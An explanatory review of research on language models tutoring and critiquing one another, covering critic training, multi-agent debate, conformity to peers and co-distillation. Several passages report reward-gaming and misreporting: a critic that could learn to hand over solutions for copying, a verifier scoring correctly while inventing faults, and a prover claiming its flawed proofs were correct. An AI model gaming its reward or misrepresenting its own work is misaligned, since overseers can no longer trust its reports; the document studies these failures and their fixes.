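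Tutors also have to decide how much of the solution to reveal. Teo and colleagues classified the messages that models and people wrote while watching the student work on 30 brain teasers. Models gave the full solution in 14% of their messages, compared with 5% for people, and nearly gave it away in another 45%, compared with 30% for people. On the debugging problems, the student did better when it had to answer immediately after the message than when it could keep reasoning, which suggests that it was mostly copying.

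If the system only needs a correct answer, copying does no harm as long as the tutor is right, but it teaches the student little it can use again. Teo and colleagues gave the student a new problem that needed the same skill, with the whole tutored episode in its prompt. Its accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers, but none of these differences was reliable. Saha and colleagues had a better result with a weaker student, whose prompt gained more questions explained by the teacher over five rounds. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when the prompt contained the same kind of questions without explanations. Several worked explanations of similar questions may carry over better than a correction of one mistake.

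### Training a tutor to write better critiques

Checking whether a critique worked is easier than judging its quality directly. Xie and colleagues used this to train a critic for code with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The student, whose weights stay fixed, revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

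Training starts with examples, because most critiques from an untrained model don't help. Xie and colleagues ran each program and turned the result into a hint for the critic: praise the program briefly if it passes, suggest starting again if every test fails, or look at the exact error if only some fail. They then fine-tuned the critic to write the same critiques without the hints.

In the second stage the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and training compares their rewards. If R is a critique's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group, its advantage is

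A = (R − μ) / σ

If one of four critiques leads to a passing program, the mean reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43, so the successful critique has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training then makes the successful critique more likely and the others less likely. When all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from the comparison.

Xie and colleagues report fixed and broken programs as shares of all problems. Qwen2.5-Coder's fix rate is the share fixed divided by the share that was wrong at first. Its break rate is the share broken divided by the share that was right at first, which was 7.9%.

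| Critic | Fix rate | Break rate | Solved after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 26% | 10.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |

Fine-tuning on examples made the critic better at prompting repairs but also much more likely to spoil a correct program. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of correct programs spoiled, or break rate, to 11%, and that reduction accounts for most of the improvement over the fine-tuned critic. The break rates are based on few programs because the student got so few right to begin with. After three rounds with the trained critic, the student solved 15.2% of the problems. The critic also raised GPT-4o, a stronger student, from 20.6% to 23.0% in one round. On an easier set of problems, where Qwen2.5-Coder already solved 77.8%, the critic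 added only one percentage point.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, extend the idea to agents that take many steps. They stop an agent at a random point in a task and have the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent finishes the task once with each piece, and the critic is rewarded based on whether the agent succeeds. Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong, which is hard to do when a step that looks pointless may turn up information the agent needs later. In use, the agent chooses when to call the critic, up to three times per task.

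They tested the critic on 200 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The agent, a Qwen model with four billion weights, answered 21.6% correctly on its own, 23.3% with an untrained critic of the same size and 46.9% with the trained one. Kimi K3, a much larger model, answered 38.6% correctly on its own, 30.2% with an untrained copy of itself as critic and 51.0% with the small trained critic. A model's ability to answer questions is evidently a poor guide to the quality of its advice. The gains were smaller when agents had to search Wikipedia for the facts, and on one unfamiliar set of web-search tasks a trained critic lowered a stronger agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

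Polezhaev and colleagues point out a weakness in rewarding results. On a short task, the critic may learn to solve the problem itself and tell the student to copy the solution, which would earn the same reward as a helpful explanation. The training also includes no check that the faults a critique describes are real.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed the problem of a verifier inventing faults in a system that writes and checks mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its first reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is a human expert's score. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a step, a verifier that scores it 0.5 earns the full reward even if it reports a fault in a sound step instead. A student following that critique would rewrite the sound step and leave the gap.

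So Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults in an analysis exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated examples of the verifier's analyses to provide its training data. The verifier's reward, given a correctly formatted reply, then became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's rating of the analysis

and the invented complaint in the example now earns nothing if the meta-verifier recognises it. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had pushed the verifier towards whatever the meta-verifier rates highly. An independent check by mathematicians would be better evidence that the verifier invents fewer faults.

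The model that wrote the proofs had the opposite problem. When it assessed its own proof in the same reply, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24 in the model's reward. A model that writes a worthless proof therefore earns 0.24 if it accurately explains the flaws and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the mathematicians who marked its proofs, though this doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

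### Two critiques of one program

One of the APPS problems that Özdemir and Oztop print concerns a factory that starts with a parts in storage. Each day it adds the remainder of its current stock divided by m, and it stops producing if that remainder is ever zero. Given a and m, both at most 100,000, the program must print whether production eventually stops. Here is an invented attempt with a fault:

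```
a, m = map(int, input().split())
for day in range(10):
    a = a + a % m
    if a % m == 0:
        print("Yes")
        break
else:
    print("No")
```

The program gives the right answers to both examples in the problem statement. A generic critique might read: "The approach is reasonable, but the code may fail on some edge cases. Check the loop and make sure the solution handles large inputs." This is true, but it would fit thousands of other programs. In response, the student may rewrite the update rule, which was already correct, or add checks that change nothing.

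A specific critique might read: "The update rule is right, but the loop stops after ten days. Try a = 1 and m = 65,536. The remainder doubles each day and reaches zero on day 16, so the answer is Yes, but your program prints No. Work out the longest this can take when m is at most 100,000, and extend the loop to cover it." This critique identifies which line to change and which to leave alone, so the student is less likely to break working code. The student still has to find the new limit, which is 16 days. It can also test the critique before changing anything by running the program on the suggested input. If the tutor had invented the fault, the program would print Yes.

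## Deciding when to accept a peer's correction

The student in the factory example can test a correction by running its program. Most questions have no such test, so the student has to judge whether its peer is right. It needs to accept some corrections to fix its own errors, but accepting all of them would introduce its peer's errors. Researchers have studied this decision mostly in multi-agent debate, where several models read one another's answers and may then change their own.

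### How a debate runs

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual debate procedure. Each model first answers the question alone. In each later round, all the models receive the question again, along with everyone's answers and reasoning from the round before, and write new answers at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. In a sparse debate, each model reads only some of the others' answers, which saves tokens. In a centralised debate, one model reads all the answers and writes the update.

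Because a debate ends in a vote, its advantage over a single model may come from the voting alone. To separate the two, Choi and colleagues also took a vote on the first answers, before any model had read another's. They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic and common sense. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
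|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote scored highest and used the least compute of the group methods. It needs five answers, while a two-round debate needs fifteen, ten of them written after a long prompt. Much of the debate's shortfall with Qwen came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without the arithmetic and word problems, the debate scored slightly higher than the vote for Qwen (70.3% against 69.1%) and slightly lower for Llama (64.7% against 66.1%). So the results are better evidence that voting produces most of the gain than that discussion generally does harm.

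The pattern was similar for a larger Qwen model with 32 billion weights. When the copies had different roles, such as doctor or programmer, debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions and voting scored 82.4%, but voting led by more than four points on word problems.

### Why accuracy stays level

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of how beliefs change in a debate. Each language model starts with a positive weight for every possible answer, α₁ to α_K, and gives answer k with probability α_k divided by the sum of the weights. In the full version, it first draws the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, which gives each answer the same probability on average. After reading a round of answers, including its own, the language model adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time that answer appeared. This update follows from Bayes' rule if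 every answer is equally good evidence.

Let p be the model's probability of giving the correct answer and A the sum of its weights. Suppose it reads n answers, and the models that wrote them have an average probability p̄ of being right. It can then expect np̄ of those answers to be correct, so

expected p after the round = (Ap + np̄) / (A + n)

If p̄ = p, the right-hand side is p, so p is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. On any one question, the debate may push a model towards the right answer or away from it, but these shifts cancel out, so on average the models break as many right answers as they fix wrong ones. Choi and colleagues checked this by plotting the average accuracy of the five copies over the rounds, and the lines were nearly flat.

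In an invented example, three copies of a model answer a question with two options. Each copy starts with a weight of 3 on the right option and 2 on the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. If two copies answer correctly and one doesn't, reading all three answers raises each copy's weights to 5 and 3, which gives it a 62.5% chance of being right.

| First answers | How often | Vote on first answers | Each copy right after one round | Vote after one round is right |
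|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three right | 21.6% | right | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Two right, one wrong | 43.2% | right | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| One right, two wrong | 28.8% | wrong | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Three wrong | 6.4% | wrong | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Average | | 64.8% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

The vote on first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one round of debate, each copy is still right 60% of the time, as the theorem requires, and the vote is right 64.2% of the time. The discussion rescues 16.4% of all questions from a wrong first vote and loses 17.0% that the first vote had right. The vote gets slightly worse because all three copies have now read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together. (The mathematical model probably exaggerates how often copies that agree will change their minds, because it draws every answer afresh in each round.)

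The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the answers a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This fails if the peers have better evidence. Suppose a student is right 40% of the time and reads its own answer and those of two peers that are right 80% of the time, and that every model's weights again add up to 5. The student's expected accuracy rises to 50%. But the peers also read the student's answer, so each peer's expected accuracy falls to 75%, and the group's average stays the same. Choi and colleagues similarly extend the theorem to mixed groups, using a measure of the whole group's belief that also stays level on average. A student with a well-informed tutor therefore gains most if only the student updates.

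The other assumption is that a right answer carries no more weight than a wrong one. This may be false if correct reasoning is easier to verify than faulty reasoning. Suppose that in the three-copy example each right answer adds 2 to its weight and each wrong answer still adds 1. After one round, each copy is right 66.3% of the time. The vote is right 72.4% of the time, well above the vote on first answers. Whether debate is worth using therefore depends on whether the models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

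To see how much such a preference could achieve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key during the debate, so that once a copy of Qwen gave the right answer, it kept that answer in all later rounds. Average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, six points above the vote on first answers. A real system has no answer key, so they also tried the majority's answer as a substitute. In one version, a copy keeps its answer if it matches the last round's majority. In another, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both reached 76.3% after two rounds, about three points better than ordinary debate but just below the vote. This makes sense, since the majority's answer holds no information that the vote didn't already use.

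### What makes a model change its answer

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks it to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these changes from those that peers cause. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions. They disagreed on 1,040, which gave 5,200 copy-question pairs to test. Each copy answered these questions again under three separate conditions: after reflecting alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

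In 37% of the pairs, the copy changed its answer after reflecting alone, so a study that counted every change in a debate as persuasion would greatly overstate the peers' influence. The copy kept its answer after reflection in 3,277 cases, and in 29.3% of these it switched to a peer's answer when it saw only what the others had chosen, without their reasons. These 960 switches turned 349 wrong answers into right ones and 295 right answers into wrong ones, and the other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In a further 487 cases, the copy switched only when it saw its peers' reasoning. These switches corrected 146 wrong answers but made 166 right answers wrong, so the reasoning slightly reduced accuracy among the answers that peers' choices alone had not changed.

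Unlike the models in the theorem, GPT-4o seems to give right answers somewhat more weight than wrong ones, but the raw counts obscure this. For about half of the wrong answers that survived reflection, none of the other four copies had the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore considered only wrong answers with at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers supported each copy's first answer. After this adjustment, copies that saw only their peers' answers, without reasoning, corrected 33.1% of these wrong answers and abandoned 24.4% of right ones.

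This advantage raised the accuracy of individual copies but not that of the group.

| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Group vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reflecting alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

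Compared with reflection, seeing the full reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others. Individual accuracy can rise without improving the vote, because a copy that joins an already correct majority doesn't change the outcome. The 3.7-point gain in individual accuracy over reflection would still matter for a single student with a tutor.

The number of peers behind an answer strongly influences whether a model accepts it. When Hao and colleagues constructed the peers' answers themselves, GPT-4o's accuracy was 14.0% if one of four peers was right, 61.2% if two were, and 89.2% if three were. A lone correct peer evidently has little influence when the other three agree on a wrong answer.

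A peer's wrong answer is more persuasive when it comes with a plausible explanation. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt that presented the right answer as its own, along with a message from one peer giving a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons, and 87% of the time when the peer gave a plausible wrong argument about that question. The rates were lower for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (20% and 37%) and Qwen3-Plus (23% and 54%). The researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4o was easily misled, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

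The student's account of why it changed its mind may not help much in judging the decision. Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changed answers in debate already matched the answer the model would give after reasoning, compared with 22% in solitary reflection. The gap was similar for Gemma and smaller for Llama. So the model had often effectively settled on its new answer before it wrote any argument for it.

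Batra and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the peer. Telling the models that the peer had a good or poor record on similar questions changed their preferences more than telling them it was a professor or an ordinary member of the public. It is sensible to give more weight to the peer's record than to its status, but the records in the experiment were invented, and a false record would presumably influence the models as much as a true one.

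### Agreement and the cost of reading peers

When copies of a model agree after a long debate, their matching answers are little better as evidence than one answer, even though the agreement looks like confirmation. Batra and colleagues compared three debating copies with three that reflected separately for the same number of rounds. After twelve rounds, between 94% and 99% of the debating groups that had started in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. This fits the earlier finding that three copies are equivalent to barely more than one independent voter after such a long debate.

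When three-round debates began with two copies against one and ended unanimously, the copies settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma, and a statistically uncertain 0.5 points more accurate for Llama. The share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher with debate than with reflection. A developer who accepts unanimous answers without further checking would therefore accept more wrong answers with debate.

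Some of the apparent benefit of peers may come from a second attempt with a longer prompt. *The Cost of Consensus* tested this with teams of ten copies of a model over three rounds. In some teams, the copies debated, with each reading short versions of the other nine solutions. In others, each copy revised its answer alone or read solutions to unrelated problems. On 1,017 word problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% after debate, 61.0% after revising alone and 63.2% after reading the unrelated solutions. The unrelated text was coherent reasoning, so it may have led the model to use helpful methods, but solutions to the same problem should have helped more.

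On 100 of the same problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% after revising alone and only 20.7% after debate. A copy with the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading its peers, while a copy with a wrong answer fixed it only 11% of the time. For Llama, the differences between debate and revising alone were too small to be reliable. Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, mostly for reading. Letting each copy read fewer peers reduces token use but does little to reduce conformity. On the word problems, copies of Qwen adopted the most common peer answer 69% of the time when they read two peers and 73% when they read nine.

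### One misinformed model in a discussion

The peers in these experiments differ mostly by chance, but in practice a peer may be wrong because it has read something false, such as a bad search result. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle et al., 2026) tests this by giving a false passage to one, two or all three of the models in a group. All the models followed the same instructions, and none was told to deceive. The baseline was a vote among three separate answers, with the same number of models having read the passage. The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on questions of common sense, moral judgement and fact.

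With one misinformed model, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points. In a vote, the other two models outnumber the misinformed one, while a debate gives it a chance to persuade them. Debate can still look robust if the developer compares it only with a single misinformed model, because two of the three debaters never saw the false passage.

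When two or all three models had read the passage, the result was often reversed. Debate beat the vote by up to 24 points for GLM and GPT-OSS. With Llama, debate beat the vote in some of these tests but did worse on the common-sense questions. Debate probably helped because it let models that resisted the passage challenge a misled majority, whereas a vote just counts that majority. Even so, when all three models had read the passage, debate ended 16 to 45 points below a single model that hadn't read it. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had confirmed to be misleading, so these figures apply to particularly effective misinformation.

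A misinformed model's answer spread because that model disagreed with its peers so often. An uninformed model that disagreed with a peer was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if the peer had read the false passage than if the peer had not. The models took turns speaking in these debates, and the others adopted the misinformed model's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. Letting the last speaker decide for the group is therefore risky when only one model is misinformed.

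Becker and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three models had read the false passage, the warning raised the accuracy of the vote after debate by up to 18 points, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. A separate verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, probably because the models had already stated their answers. These tests cover only a single discussion; a later section discusses false beliefs that spread over many conversations.

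### When discussion rescues a correct minority

Discussion can also spread correct information. Becker and colleagues ran debates in which the passage was true and supported the right answer. On the common-sense questions, giving it to one model out of three produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, whereas giving one model a false passage caused 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and GLM showed none there, but the result is encouraging for tutoring, where one model is supposed to know something the others don't.

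Mixed teams also show some benefit from debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B in groups of three. In a team with one of each model, two rounds of debate raised the accuracy of the vote from 57.8% to 63.4% on general-knowledge questions and from 86.8% to 90.2% on word problems. The vote could not have improved unless the right answer sometimes overcame an initial majority. But the accuracy of a team with one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on the general-knowledge questions, and all ten teams tested did worse after debate on a set of common-sense questions. Each figure comes from samples of 100 questions, repeated five times, so differences of a point or two mean little.

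The type of question probably affects whether a minority can persuade the majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The models discussed the players one at a time and could check each claim against the other players' statements. Wu and colleagues report that effective teams overturned a wrong consensus and that sound reasoning was the best predictor of improvement, although pressure from the majority still discouraged correction. The models' ability and diversity mattered much more than the order of discussion or whether they could see one another's confidence.

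A system can also rescue a correct minority by deciding when to overrule the vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) held two-round debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. In 686 debates the models ended up split two to one, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of them, about one in four. Always siding with the dissenter would lower accuracy, but doing so only when it was right would raise the accuracy of the final vote from 74.3% to 84.3%.

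He and colleagues described each split debate with 22 measurements. Ten cover how the models behaved, such as whether the dissenter kept its position, whether it offered new arguments, and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. Four describe the pattern of votes, and GPT-4o supplied the other eight by assessing the quality of the reasoning without seeing the correct answer. From these, a set of decision trees, trained on debates with known answers, estimates the probability P that the dissenter is right. The system applies the rule

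overturn the vote if P > τ

and otherwise leaves the vote alone. The threshold τ ranged from 0.60 for word problems to 0.94 for common-sense questions about what a pronoun refers to. For each set of questions, He and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest net gain while preserving at least 95% of correct majority decisions.

The rule overturned 48 votes, 39 correctly and nine wrongly, for a net gain of 30 correct answers out of 1,754, or 1.7 percentage points. It worked best on word problems, where all 11 reversals were correct. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the winner directly, it sided with a correct dissenter 70 times but wrongly overturned 94 votes, so accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A system that overrules the majority has to be selective, because each wrong reversal cancels the gain from a correct one.

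The measured gain may be somewhat too high because He and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to report the result. One set contained only 33 split debates. Using a single threshold for all the questions reduced the gain to 1.1 points. They compared the rule only with methods applied after the debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule beats a vote on the first answers.

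### Rules for accepting a correction

The simplest safeguard is for every model to answer alone before it reads a peer's message. Without a first answer, a developer can't tell whether a correction fixed an error, introduced one or repeated what the student already thought. It also helps to let the student reconsider alone before the peer's message arrives. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, this produced all of the group's gain with 36% fewer tokens than a discussion with full reasoning. Reconsidering alone can still turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the first answer should stay on record.

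The student should then ask for a reason that it can check. "I am confident the answer is B" gives it nothing to verify, and GPT-4o responded to that kind of statement much as it did to a bare answer. A specific argument is more useful only if the student checks it, because plausible wrong arguments were the most persuasive messages. In a calculation, the peer could point to the line where the error occurs, and the student could redo that line before it looks at the peer's final answer. For a factual claim, the peer could quote a supporting sentence from a document. The evidence for this rule is indirect and comes mainly from the harm done by unchecked arguments and from the logic puzzles, where sound reasoning was associated with improvement.

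A general instruction to be more independent is not a good substitute. Hao and colleagues predicted which copies were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted the top fifth to be more independent. Those copies made fewer harmful switches but also fewer helpful ones, and accuracy didn't detectably change. The predictions did not reliably distinguish helpful switches from harmful ones.

When a test exists, the system should run it and accept the correction only if the new answer passes. The student can run both versions of a program on the same inputs, or substitute each solution back into an equation. A reliable test has nearly the same effect as the answer key in Choi and colleagues' experiment, because it keeps right answers while letting wrong ones change. In the code experiment by Xie and colleagues described earlier, the student saw test results together with its own critique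 and broke none of its correct programs. But tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover. The faulty factory program passes both examples in its problem statement, so a student that relied on those alone would reject a correct critique.

If no test is available, a developer can take a vote using the models' first answers. The models have already written these, and later messages can't make them more alike. The developer can keep the result unless the discussion produces evidence that the voters lacked, such as a document only one model had read. If there are enough past debates with known answers, a rule like Minority Sentinel's can help decide which disputes are worth reopening. The vote is least reliable when most of the models have read the same false source, because their answers then repeat the same error. In that case, the system needs another source, or at least a warning to the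 models before they answer.

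## Training two models on each other's feedback

Two models can also train on each other's corrections, which gives both right and wrong corrections a lasting effect. The most fully described method is on-policy co-distillation (OPCoD), which Byeon and colleagues published in June 2026. It trains the models on written comments and uses several filters meant to keep bad comments from affecting the weights.

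### Why not train one model on everything?

A developer who wants a model to know both physics and chemistry could fine-tune it on both, but this risks negative transfer, in which updates that improve performance in one field worsen it in another. *CARE-RL* (2026) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning in three stages, first on following instructions, then on chat, then on mathematics. Its score for following instructions fell from 38.6 after the first stage to 36.7 after the last, a loss of about a fifth of what it had gained. Early training can also make later training less effective. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), a model trained on mathematics before chat ended 9.6 points lower in chat than one trained only on chat. When chat came first, the loss in mathematics was only 1.3 points.

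Mixing the fields from the start doesn't always solve the problem. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that a model trained on four fields together did worse than copies each trained on one field. But the harm can be small. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several fields with one trained only on mathematics, and the mixed model did better on 16 of 30 competition problems and worse on 11.

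Another solution is to train a specialist in each field and then distil them into one student. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with five specialists. The student answers a question, and the specialist in that field supplies its probabilities for each token of the answer. This teaching goes in one direction and produces a single model. OPCoD keeps both specialists, and each is meant to learn the other's field from its own attempts and its peer's comments.

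### Learning from a comment that won't be there later

OPCoD builds on self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). In SDPO, a copy of the model receives the question with extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution, and rescores the model's existing answer token by token. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, as described in the first section.

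In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the model writes a short program that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." For most of the program, the copy of the model given this feedback makes nearly the same predictions as the original. Their predictions differ at the few tokens where the mistake lies, so training changes the predictions there most. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole program one score, and the model would need many attempts to learn which part was wrong.

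The aim is for the model to give the better answer without the feedback, which *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes as compiling the feedback away. But *DemoPSD* (2026) points out that no student can match the copy's probabilities exactly, because they depend on information the student never sees. If two comments on the same question would lead to different next steps, the student can only learn a compromise between them. Further training may then teach it to associate particular questions with their answers, and *DemoPSD* reports that SDPO's performance peaks early and then gradually declines.

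### One round, step by step

Byeon and colleagues started with three copies of Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned each on worked solutions in physics, chemistry or materials science. GPT-5-mini was given the correct answers and wrote the solutions, so the copies were trained on an outside model's output before they were trained on each other's feedback.

They then paired the specialists and trained each pair on multiple-choice questions from both fields. In the first half of a round, one model is the student and the other is the tutor, whose weights stay fixed:

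1. The student answers each question eight times.
2. The tutor reads the question and each answer, and writes a comment on each.
3. The system checks the eight answers against the answer key and keeps the earliest correct one, if there is one.
4. A copy of the student reads the question, the correct answer and the tutor's comment, and computes new probabilities for each token of the student's attempt.
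5. The student's weights change so that, given only the question, its probabilities move closer to the copy's.

The models then swap roles. Each model receives 100 updates in total, with 32 questions per update, so a tutor may write as many as 25,600 comments. The two pairings with chemistry had two rounds of 50 updates, and materials with physics had five rounds of 20. (The published pseudocode freezes both tutors at the start of a round, while the implementation notes say that the second half loads the model just trained. It is therefore unclear whether the second tutor uses what it learned in the first half.)

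The student minimises this loss, averaged over questions x and its own answers y:

L = (1/|y|) Σₜ D( π_S(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_T(· | x, s, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. π_S gives the student's probabilities for every possible next token. π_T gives the copy's, which also depend on the correct answer s and the tutor's comment f. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the loss averages D over the answer's tokens so that long answers don't count for more than short ones. The loss changes only the student, because otherwise the copy might learn to ignore the comment. After each update, the copy's weights move 5% of the way towards the student's current weights.

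For D, Byeon and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, then

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section. As an invented example, suppose the student has reached the vibrational part of a heat-capacity problem. It gives "add" a probability of 70%, "subtract" 20% and everything else 10%. After reading the tutor's comment, the copy gives "add" 20% and "subtract" 70%. D is then 0.147, while at a token where the two agree it is zero. Most of the pressure to change therefore falls on the step that the comment was about.

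The comment matters most when all eight attempts fail, because there is then no correct answer to show the copy. If the student answers a question correctly with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% for p = 0.1 and 6% for p = 0.3. Reinforcement learning that compares answers learns nothing from such a group, so *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used self-distillation for these groups only and gave the copy the reference solution. In OPCoD, the copy has only the peer's comment, so a good comment can help a lot, but there is no correct answer to offset a bad one.

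### Which model may tutor

A tutor that knows too little about a field can lead a student to change a right answer to a wrong one. In one example from Byeon and colleagues, the student had to give a compound's log D, which measures how readily it dissolves in fat compared with water. The student correctly ruled out a very high value because the compound contains polar groups. The tutor then gave too much weight to the compound's large aromatic framework, and the student switched to the high value.

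OPCoD therefore tests both models on a validation set before each round and blocks the comments of a tutor that falls too far behind. Let s_d be the tutor's score in field d, and s*_d the better of the two models' scores. The tutor's gap is the sum of its relative shortfalls:

Δ = Σ_d (s*_d − s_d) / s*_d

A model may tutor if Δ is at most 0.2. Otherwise its peer receives no comments in that round and trains only with its own correct answers, as in SDPO.

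In the physics–chemistry pair, the physics-stronger model starts with 51.6 in physics and 37.3 in chemistry, and the chemistry-stronger model with 48.6 and 56.3. The physics-stronger model has no shortfall in physics, but it is 19 points behind in chemistry, which gives it a gap of 19/56.3, or 0.34. It has to stay silent. The chemistry-stronger model is 3 points behind in physics, so its gap is 3/51.6, or 0.06, and it may tutor. These are test scores, whereas the real gate uses validation scores that Byeon and colleagues don't report. The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

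| Pair | Tutor | Gap from starting scores | Gap from final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics–chemistry | physics-stronger | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Physics–chemistry | chemistry-stronger | 0.06 | 0 |
| Chemistry–materials | chemistry-stronger | 0.14 | 0 |
| Chemistry–materials | materials-stronger | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Materials–physics | materials-stronger | 0.07 | 0 |
| Materials–physics | physics-stronger | 0.14 | 0.08 |

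If the validation scores were similar, only one model taught the other at first in two of the three pairs. The tutoring was probably less mutual than the method's name suggests.

The gate also excludes some models that differ in useful ways. Byeon and colleagues give the example of two models that score 100 and 70 in one field and 70 and 100 in the other. Each has a gap of 0.3, so neither may tutor, even though each could teach the other a good deal. They reason that the student's own answers are already better in its strong field. But the gate would therefore exclude a weak specialist whose rare knowledge could make it a valuable peer. The validation set has only 60 problems, balanced between the fields, so a tutor near the limit may pass or fail by chance. The physics-stronger model in the materials–physics pair would have failed if its materials score had been about four points lower.

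To check that the gate excludes the right tutors, Byeon and colleagues had the initial students answer questions, read a peer's comments and answer again. Tutors that would fail the gate led students to change 6.53% of their right answers to wrong ones, compared with 2.77% for tutors that would pass. The difference held at every level of difficulty. When the student had answered correctly only once in eight attempts, the rates were 21.9% for excluded tutors and 13.8% for admitted ones. Even on questions in a tutor's stronger field, they were 5.12% and 3.56%. In all these cases, the prompt also contained one of the student's own correct answers, which should have made the student harder to mislead.

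Byeon and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the comments fixed, so the break rates alone can't show that the excluded tutors did more harm than good. For a student that is right 56.3% of the time and a tutor with a break rate of 6.53%, the formula in the first section gives a break-even fix rate of 8.4%, which a tutor could plausibly exceed.

In their ablation, Byeon and colleagues changed only the gate. The results suggest that comments from an excluded tutor may be better than none. They tried four rules on the physics–chemistry pair. With no comments, the student stronger in physics improved in chemistry but ended below its starting score in physics. The same happened when a tutor that failed the gate could still comment on its stronger field. When both tutors always commented, both students improved in both fields, and the full gate gave higher scores still.

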